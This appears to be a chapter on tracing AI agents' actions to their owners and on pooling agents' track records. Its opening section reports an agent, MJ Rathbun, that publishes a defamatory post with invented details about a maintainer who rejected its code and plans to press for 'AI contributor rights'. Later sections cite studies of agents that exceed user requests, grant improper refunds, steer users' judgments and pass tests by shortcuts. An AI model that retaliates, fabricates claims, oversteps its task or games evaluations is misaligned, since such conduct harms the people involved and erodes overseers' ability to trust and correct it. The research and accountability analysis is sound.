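The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and worked through a GitHub account. It ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on a personal computer. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post dated 10 February, describes replacing all 52 uses of one function in 20 of matplotlib's files with faster alternatives. The automated tests failed almost at once because the agent had not allowed for data of different shapes.

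Willison (2026) noted that Matplotlib had labelled the task a "Good first issue", which marks it as suitable for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and the project had reserved the task for people. He had spent longer describing the task than it would have taken him to do it, so that a beginner could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the change was not worth making.

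The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material and presented invented details as fact. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), listed the agent's next steps, which included recording future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent later apologised but left the attack online. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to the agent's blog rather than to his own post.

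### What the public history showed

Readers could follow the agent's proposals, comments and blog posts almost hour by hour. Shambaugh collected its GitHub activity, using a method a reader had sent him, and found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The agent published the attack eight hours into that period. The regular activity is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence about who decided to attack Shambaugh, because the owner could have sent a one-line instruction at any point and GitHub would not have recorded it.

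The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The owner said they had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. Most of their messages to it were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online, but did not explain why they kept the agent running for six days afterwards.

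| Question | Public history | Owner's later statement |
|---|---|---|
| When did the agent act? | Day and night for 59 hours | Does not dispute this |
| What had the owner told it to do? | Only the agent's description of its mission | A personality file and short messages |
| Which model did it use? | Not shown | Several, from different providers |
| Who ran it? | Not shown | Still anonymous |

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. The last possibility is more plausible given an estimate he cites from Tsinghua University, that people posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. His odds rest partly on the owner's statement, which outsiders can't verify, so the AI Incident Database's *An AI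 Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is probably right to say that the agent "allegedly" published the post. The messages between owner and agent would do more to settle the question than any amount of GitHub activity, but only the owner could supply them.

An old copy of the agent's personality file would also help, because OpenClaw agents can edit this file. The version the owner released contains the line "Don't stand down", and the owner did not know when that line had appeared. If the owner wrote it, they configured the agent to be combative, whereas if the agent added it, the owner's fault was failing to check the file for changes.

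According to its personality file, the agent MJ Rathbun starts each session afresh with only its files as memory, so by the strict definition in *IDs for AI Systems*, many instances posted under that name. The configuration and the model could also change between sessions. Probably only the owner stayed the same throughout, and the owner was missing from the public history.

### A history with nobody to answer for it

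Shambaugh compares the agent with Ars Technica, a technology news site that covered the story using quotations an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Readers knew whom to complain to, and left more than 1,300 comments under the site's statement. The site's business depends on its readers' trust, whereas MJ Rathbun's owner could avoid the consequences.

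Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account so that the record would survive. The account soon went quiet. Its history is still useful for learning how such an agent can behave, but it does little to deter the owner, who could copy the agent's files to a new account within minutes.

Both conditions that made a bad record harmless in the eBay calculation apply here. A new account takes almost no effort to open, and a project that sets aside easy tasks for beginners welcomes new names.

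Before the owner appeared, Shambaugh had devised a test for anyone claiming to own the agent. The claimant would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. The test is sensible, but passing it, like holding a token on a blockchain, proves only control. The owner showed control by publishing a statement on the agent's blog, but remained anonymous.

### From an act to a person

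To trace an action to the agent's owner, an investigator has to connect the action to an instance of the agent, the instance to the permission someone gave it, and the permission to a verified name. Instance identifiers like those *IDs for AI Systems* proposes make the first connection.

A signed delegation makes the second. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, combine delegation with *verifiable credentials*, digital statements that a recipient can check for tampering. For the school's paper order, a scheme of this kind could work as follows:

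1. A firm that checks identities confirms that the school exists and issues it a credential.
2. The school signs a delegation, which says that the agent with a certain public key may order up to £300 of stationery until 31 July.
3. The agent sends the supplier both documents with its order, and signs the order with its own private key.
4. The supplier checks the three signatures, the limit and the date, and looks up whether the school has withdrawn its permission.

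The supplier would have noticed that forty pallets cost more than £300. If the administrator then deletes the agent, the school signs a new delegation for the replacement. The two instances share no key, but the supplier can connect them because both delegations name the school.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South et al., 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, also calls for agents to be distinguishable from their users. When an agent uses a person's login, the service can't tell which of them acted. The paper recommends explicit delegation, in which the agent proves what it is allowed to do for the user and stays identifiable as a separate party.

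In the matplotlib case, the owner had told the agent to blog frequently, so an accurate delegation would have included permission to publish posts. That delegation would have shown who let the agent publish, but not whether they wanted that particular post.

The third connection, from permission to name, can stay private. A deployer that runs agents for customers can keep a table that matches each identifier to a customer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes a form of identity binding in which a trusted intermediary does the same. The platform where an agent acts is probably a better place for the table than the company that supplies the model. MJ Rathbun's owner switched between model providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Each provider might have been able to identify its customer, but it would have held only fragments of the record, while GitHub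 held all the agent's activity on its platform.

Ramil and colleagues would also record a fingerprint of the model and check the agent's behaviour against it. They want to catch owners who earn trust with one model and then secretly substitute another, which a delegation alone wouldn't reveal. But MJ Rathbun's owner routinely changed models, and such a check might not reliably distinguish routine changes from deceit. An owner who rents a commercial model also usually can't calculate its fingerprint, because the provider doesn't release the model.

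### What the standards cover so far

Most of the technical parts already exist. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has standardised *decentralised identifiers*, which anyone can create from a public key without a central registrar. They suit agents that start and stop quickly, but Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register as many as they like at negligible cost, which is why their scheme needs the delegation as well. OAuth, an older standard, lets a program use somebody's account with limited permissions. SPIFFE, an industry standard for cloud computing, identifies the machine or software container that a program runs in, but not which model is running or on whose behalf.

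There is no agreement on how to combine these parts for agents that deal with strangers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an August 2026 framework for Australia's industry department, still lists agent identity standards among the gaps for researchers and standards bodies to fill. It divides deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents and can impose any identifier. In the second, several organisations share an environment and can agree on one. The third covers open environments, such as GitHub's public projects, where no central authority governs the agents and the controls therefore depend on public infrastructure and collective action. The matplotlib case belongs to this third tier, where an identity standard would be most useful and is hardest to introduce.

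### Ten agents in a row

Suppose an owner runs ten purchasing agents one after another and deletes each as soon as it gets an order wrong. The first nine each handle 20 orders and get the 20th wrong. The tenth has handled 20 orders without a mistake and now approaches a new supplier.

| What the supplier can see | Orders | Spoiled | What the supplier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenth agent's record | 20 | 0 | Little, because this owner's current agent always has a clean record |
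| Ten separate records | 200 | 9 | Some agents spoil orders, but there may be ten different owners |
| One joined record | 200 | 9 | This owner's agents spoil about one order in 22 |

If an owner's agents spoil 5% of their orders, about 36% of those agents will complete 20 orders without a mistake. If they spoil 1%, about 82% will. The tenth agent's clean record is therefore weak evidence that its owner is careful. The joined record is far stronger evidence of carelessness, because an owner with a 1% rate would have only about a 0.02% chance of nine or more spoiled orders in 200.

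Careful owners also gain from combining their agents' records. After 20 orders with none spoiled, a supplier can be 95% confident only that the rate of spoiled orders is below about 14%. After 200, that limit falls to about 1.5%, so some owners would probably link their agents voluntarily. If most did, suppliers could treat a missing link as a warning, as they could a missing record in an established market.

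As with any joined logs, the record should note what changed between one agent and the next. An owner might abuse this by announcing a new version after every mistake. But a supplier who sees nine corrected versions, each followed by another spoiled order, has evidence that the owner's corrections don't work.

### Anonymity and disclosure on a showing of need

Many people contribute to software under invented names, and some have good reasons, such as a hostile employer or government. A register of agents' owners could expose them. A long history can identify a person even if it doesn't include a name. Shambaugh found several clues to the owner's location and background, but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. The combined history of ten agents would probably contain more clues than the history of one.

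One reply is to disclose the name only when somebody shows a need for it. The intermediary would ask the applicant to identify a particular act, show the harm it did and explain why they need to know who was responsible. The owner could object, and a judge or independent reviewer would decide.

The applicant could often manage without the owner's name. Shambaugh wanted to know which model the agent used and what its personality file contained, and he invited the owner to contact him anonymously. An intermediary could have passed on that message the same day. It could also have suspended the agent's delegation without naming the owner. If GitHub checked delegations, that might have stopped the agent well before the six days ended.

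All this depends on the intermediary. Someone could steal its list of names, and a court can override its promises, as when one ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. The intermediary can limit the damage by giving each owner a different identifier for each setting, as Friedman and Resnick proposed for people. Suppliers could then link an owner's ten purchasing agents without learning what the same owner's coding agent does on GitHub.

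### Small developers, shell companies and self-hosted models

Verification takes money and paperwork. A large company would hardly notice, but a student with a hobby project might give up, and some people have no documents that a verifier would accept. An owner needs only one check for all their agents, so at an invented price of £20, someone with ten agents pays £2 for each. Platforms can also ask for less when less is at stake. An agent that corrects spelling doesn't need a verified owner, while one that can spend £5,000 probably does. An owner who can't get verified could put up a deposit instead.

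Matplotlib already has a simpler rule, which requires a person to take part in any new code contribution and show that they understand the change. That person doesn't need a certificate, so the maintainers have somebody to talk to but may not know who it is.

A verified owner may be a shell company with no money, so a victim could trace the agent and still recover nothing. The link still has some value, because setting up a company costs more than opening a GitHub account. If a new shell costs £200 and others treat newcomers like anyone else, the eBay formula with d = 0.95 gives a limit of 0.95 × £200 = £190, so a bad record could deter petty fraud but not the theft of £10,000. For larger sums, a supplier would want to know which person controls the company, or ask for insurance or a deposit.

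Self-hosted models are harder to deal with. Shambaugh points out that people have already installed the software for such agents on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and that no central company can shut them all down. An owner who controls the software can remove an identifier, so platforms such as GitHub would have to do the checking. GitHub could require a signed delegation whichever model an agent uses. Shambaugh wants rules that oblige platforms to enforce identification and make owners traceable.

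Such rules work only if people can tell that an agent is an agent. Shambaugh closed MJ Rathbun's proposal because the agent's own website said what it was. Another owner might conclude that an agent should pose as a person, as an agent did under several false names in AISI's tests. To prevent that, GitHub would have to verify its human users too, and everyone would lose some anonymity. That loss seems too great to justify for ordinary code contributions. Verification is easier to justify for payments, where banks already check who their customers are.

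## Anthropic's usage data: pooling the records of many copies

A supplier had a combined record of 200 orders from one owner's ten purchasing agents. A company that runs thousands of copies of one agent can combine far more records. The ease of copying agents makes a record less effective as a deterrent but more useful for prediction, because copies with the same configuration tend to behave alike, so a failure by one is evidence about the rest.

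Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) pools records from millions of interactions with agents. It covers how long agents work alone, how people supervise them and how risky the agents' actions are.

### What Anthropic pooled and what it found

Some of the data came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. The rest came from Anthropic's API, which thousands of customers use to run their own agents. The API data therefore covers Anthropic's models in many configurations rather than in a single product. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same agent, so it randomly sampled 998,481 *tool calls* (single actions, such as running a command) and studied each one separately.

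Anthropic's researchers could not read the conversations themselves. They used Clio, a tool that leaves out private details and extracts only general patterns (Anthropic, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*). For the risk analysis, Claude scored each tool call, and Clio grouped similar calls and dropped any group with too few calls or customers. Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which three outside institutions ran their own studies through it. Even without privacy concerns, nobody could have read this much material. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their own agents produce.

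| What Anthropic measured | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median time Claude works before stopping | Claude Code | About 45 seconds |
| The same for the longest 0.1% of turns | Claude Code | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025, over 45 in early January 2026 |
| Sessions in which the user approves every action automatically | Claude Code | About 20% for new users, over 40% after 750 sessions |
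| Turns that the user interrupts | Claude Code | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Tool calls with at least one apparent safeguard | API | 80% |
| Tool calls with apparent human involvement | API | 73% |
| Actions that appear irreversible | API | 0.8% |

Experienced users seem to switch from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones.

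The longest turns grew longer steadily, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, so the company thinks that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. These turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, during a period when the number of users doubled. Pooled figures can change because different people have joined, even if no user does anything differently.

None of these figures is a failure rate. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the sample contains about 8,000 of them, but the study does not show how many went wrong. Claude sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% is probably too high. The group with the highest average risk involved planting hidden code to steal access keys, but Anthropic believes that many such cases were security tests. Dropping small groups protects customers, but it also removes rare behaviour,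 which safety investigators often most want to find.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The study checked for evidence of success, such as passing tests, but its data did not show whether anyone used the code afterwards. A deployer can partly fill that gap by joining its logs to outside records. For example, *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, combines Claude Code data with productivity measures from GitHub.

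### Why cheap copying can make a record more valuable

Suppose the software company thinks there is a 10% chance that its purchasing configuration has a fault that spoils 5% of orders. Without the fault, 0.1% would go wrong. Then one school's order goes wrong. Before the order was placed, the probability that the fault existed and would spoil it was 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%, and the probability that there was no fault but the order would still go wrong was 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.09%. The probability of a fault therefore rises from 10% to about 85%. If each of the other 199 schools places an order that week, the company should expect about eight more to go wrong.

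Pooling also reveals faults too rare for a single school to notice. A fault that spoils one order in 1,000 would appear about once in 20 years at a school that places 50 orders a year. Across 200 such schools it would appear about ten times a year, often enough that someone could compare the logs and find what the cases have in common.

In the cost test, a log from one school can now change a decision that covers all 200, so L grows with the number of copies while the cost of that log stays the same. Anthropic made a change on this scale in August 2026. By default, Claude Code had asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and the company was worried that people had stopped paying attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from 14 August new sessions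 on three of Anthropic's plans would start in a mode where software checks each action instead. The change did not reach every copy, because users who had set their own default kept it, but a mistaken correction would have spread just as widely.

### No failures in 50 runs, and none in 10,000

If each run fails with probability q, the chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

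q<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were any higher, a clean record of that length would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound per run | Failures this allows in 10,000 further runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (one school's agent) | 5.8% | about 580 |
| 500 (ten schools) | 0.6% | about 60 |
| 10,000 (all 200 schools) | 0.03% | about 3 |

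To calculate the bound, the company needs only a count of runs and failures, which takes almost no effort to keep. It needs more detailed records to check the assumptions that the tasks are comparable, the runs are independent and somebody would have noticed a failure.

The pooled tasks may not all be alike. If 9,900 of the orders were for ordinary stationery and 100 were for goods in unusual units, such as forty pallets of paper, the bound for the unusual orders is about 3%, a hundred times the pooled figure.

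Runs at the same school may also succeed or fail together, because they involve the same clerk and the same suppliers. Survey statisticians make a rough allowance for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs in each group and r is the correlation within a group. With 50 runs per school and r = 0.1, the 10,000 runs count as about 1,700 independent runs, and the bound rises to 0.18%. If runs at the same school always had the same result, they would count as only 200, and the bound would be 1.5%. The company can't estimate r from a record with no failures, so it has to assume a value. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops more careful methods for safety-critical software whose runs may depend on one another.

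### Failures that nobody notices

If people notice only a share s of failures, the bound becomes roughly 3/(sn). ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* reports an experiment in which Anthropic replaced one of Claude Code's approval requests with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers stopped it, while the automatic check blocked 89%. The share of testers who stopped it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

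If schools noticed wrong orders only 13.6% of the time, 10,000 apparently clean runs would give a bound of 0.22% instead of 0.03%. That detection rate is probably too low for an order of paper, since somebody would see the delivery, but it may be too high for a small overcharge.

Some effects are visible only in pooled records. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent that Anthropic had assigned to favour a particular option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Judgment calls of this kind often have more than one reasonable answer, so the advice in a single transcript might look sensible, while someone who read thousands could see that the agent kept recommending the same option.

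Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that success rates can also hide failures. Most tests of agents record only whether the agent passed or failed each task. An agent may pass by copying the answer from a project's later history, or fail because it lacked a tool it would have in real use. Two agents can also fail the same task in very different ways, one by making a typing error and the other by deleting a whole branch of the code.

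Their main case is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles simulated airline customers and has to follow the airline's policy. The score they use is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds five times out of five. This is a strict standard, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task would score only 59%. Kirgis and colleagues ran 13 models and had other language models search the logs for tasks with faulty marking, then checked the results by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks:

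| Fault in the task | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy | 9 |
| The simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous | 8 |
| The database or the marking was wrong | 8 |

Without these tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The true correction could be somewhat smaller, because the search began with tasks that almost every agent had failed and so was more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them.

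The logs also showed that some agents were worse than their scores suggested. On 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline that chose between them by score alone would have missed this difference, and real customers may press harder than simulated ones.

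Kirgis and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that designers should simply build better tests, but designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Another is that only results matter, to which they reply that a test is supposed to predict behaviour elsewhere, and a success that came from a shortcut may not carry over. The most practical objection is that language models make mistakes when they read logs and are expensive to use on long ones. Kirgis and colleagues answer that reading a few logs closely reveals more than spending the same money on extra test runs. That seems right for common faults like those in τ-Bench, but less so for rare ones, which a small sample usually misses.

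The best way to search depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know whether an agent has ever deleted a database can accept many false alarms, because a person can check each one quickly. A company that wants to estimate how often an agent gives in to customers has to limit both false alarms and missed cases. For such estimates, Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing the model's labels with people's labels on transcripts not used to write the search instructions.

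### When the copies are less alike than they look

Small differences between configurations can make a pooled average useless. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes a study of about 7,500 runs with four coding products and six models. When the researchers removed one sentence telling Claude Code to get the user's consent, the share of runs in which it did more than the user had asked rose from 0% to 17.1%. Switching only the model inside a product changed the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points. OpenHands had rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products.

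Suppose the software company's instructions include that sentence at 180 schools, but 20 other schools have deleted it. If purchasing agents responded as Claude Code did, the pooled rate would be 1.7%. That rate is too high for the 180 schools and about a tenth of the true rate at the other 20. The company can avoid this error by storing the version of the instructions, tools and model with every run and calculating a separate rate for each version. The separate rates will be less precise because each is based on fewer runs.

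Success rates also differ between users. In Anthropic's June study, sessions with novice users ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which may exaggerate the link. Still, a school whose staff are new to purchasing should be wary of a success rate that comes mostly from experienced buyers.

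Comparisons within a pool can mislead for the same reason. According to ITmedia, Anthropic also rescored sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, so the people who had switched it on may have differed from other users in their skills or tasks. The experiment with the dangerous command is better evidence that the automatic check works, because the software and the testers were given the same command.

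Pooling is most dangerous when a failure can spread from one instance to another, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face. Ten thousand clean runs by agents that had no contact with one another are weak evidence about agents that can exchange messages. A shared outside cause can also make many instances fail together. If a supplier changes its order form, all 200 schools could receive pallets in the same week. An average of three wrong orders a year might mean three separate mistakes every year, or 200 at once every 67 years. A clean year fits either pattern, but the second would strain the company's cash and staff far more.

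### Discounting or restarting the count after an update

When the company changes the model or the instructions, it can keep its old count, discard it or give it a reduced weight:

n<sub>effective</sub> = n<sub>new</sub> + w × n<sub>old</sub>

The weight w runs from 0, for a completely new start, to 1, for an update that changes nothing relevant. With 10,000 clean runs before an update and 500 after it, the choice of w has a large effect:

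| Weight on the old runs | Effective runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.60% |
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 0.20% |
| 0.5 | 5,500 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 10,500 | 0.03% |

Engineers face the same problem with self-driving cars. In a worked example, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that 1,000 failure-free test scenarios from an old setting can replace about 120 in a new one, a weight of 0.12 each. That number depends on the example's starting assumptions, so a company can't assume it applies to purchasing agents.

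A fixed weight also overvalues a very long record. If the company is 90% sure that an update made nothing worse, a 10% doubt remains however many old runs it counts, and only runs of the new version can reduce it. The benefit of more old evidence levels off in this way in the self-driving example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), where the old version of a car had driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessors were 80% confident that the new version was safer. They still needed much more testing to support a strict safety claim. If they had been certain that the new version was at least as safe, they could have counted the old miles in full.

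Setting w by the size of the change, with a high weight for an edited sentence and a low one for a new model, can fail, since one sentence made the difference between 0% and 17.1% in the coding study. The company would do better to run the new version in a test environment on 500 old tasks from its logs. Transcripts that include the original requests and order forms therefore stay useful after an update, even when the old agent's responses have become poor evidence.

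Restarting the count at zero after an update meant to fix a known failure assumes that the fix worked. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume the fix changed nothing.

Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than one order in 1,000 goes wrong, and its 100th order fails. If it restarts the count after the fix, it needs about 3,000 orders without a failure. If it keeps the failure in the count, it needs about 4,740 orders in total with no second failure, or 4,640 more. In this simple calculation, keeping the earlier orders requires fewer new ones than restarting if the failure comes late. After a failure on the 2,000th order, for example, the company would need only about 2,740 more.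 A careful company can work out both figures and use the larger.

### When one agent's own history still matters

Pooling treats copies as interchangeable, which becomes less accurate as an agent accumulates memory, permissions and commitments. Suppose one school keeps the same purchasing agent for a year. By then the agent has written notes about which suppliers deliver late, can log in to three of their accounts, and has promised to return twenty unopened boxes by Friday. The other 199 agents started from the same configuration, but each now has different notes. Their clean runs are therefore poor evidence about a mistake in this agent's notes, although they remain good evidence about the shared instructions. For such a mistake, the company has only this agent's own 50 runs, so the upper bound is back at 5.8%.

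Anthropic's API sample would be a poor way to find such a fault, because an investigator would need to follow one agent from when it wrote the mistaken note to when it acted on the note.

Replacing the agent also now has drawbacks. A new instance without the old memory would not know about the boxes, and the school might lose its refund. The supplier would still expect the boxes back, and the three logins would still work until somebody cancelled them. If the administrator copies the old memory across, the replacement can keep the promise, but it may also have the same fault. A note that reads "this school buys paper by the pallet" would cause the same wrong order whichever instance read it.

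The company can reduce this problem by saving dated copies of the agent's memory. If it has 64 daily copies and the fault appears reliably in tests, it can start an agent from the middle copy, check for the fault, and rule out half of the remaining copies each time. Six tests are enough to find the day the bad note appeared. The administrator can then restore the memory from the day before and use the log of consequential actions to add back any promises the agent has made since.
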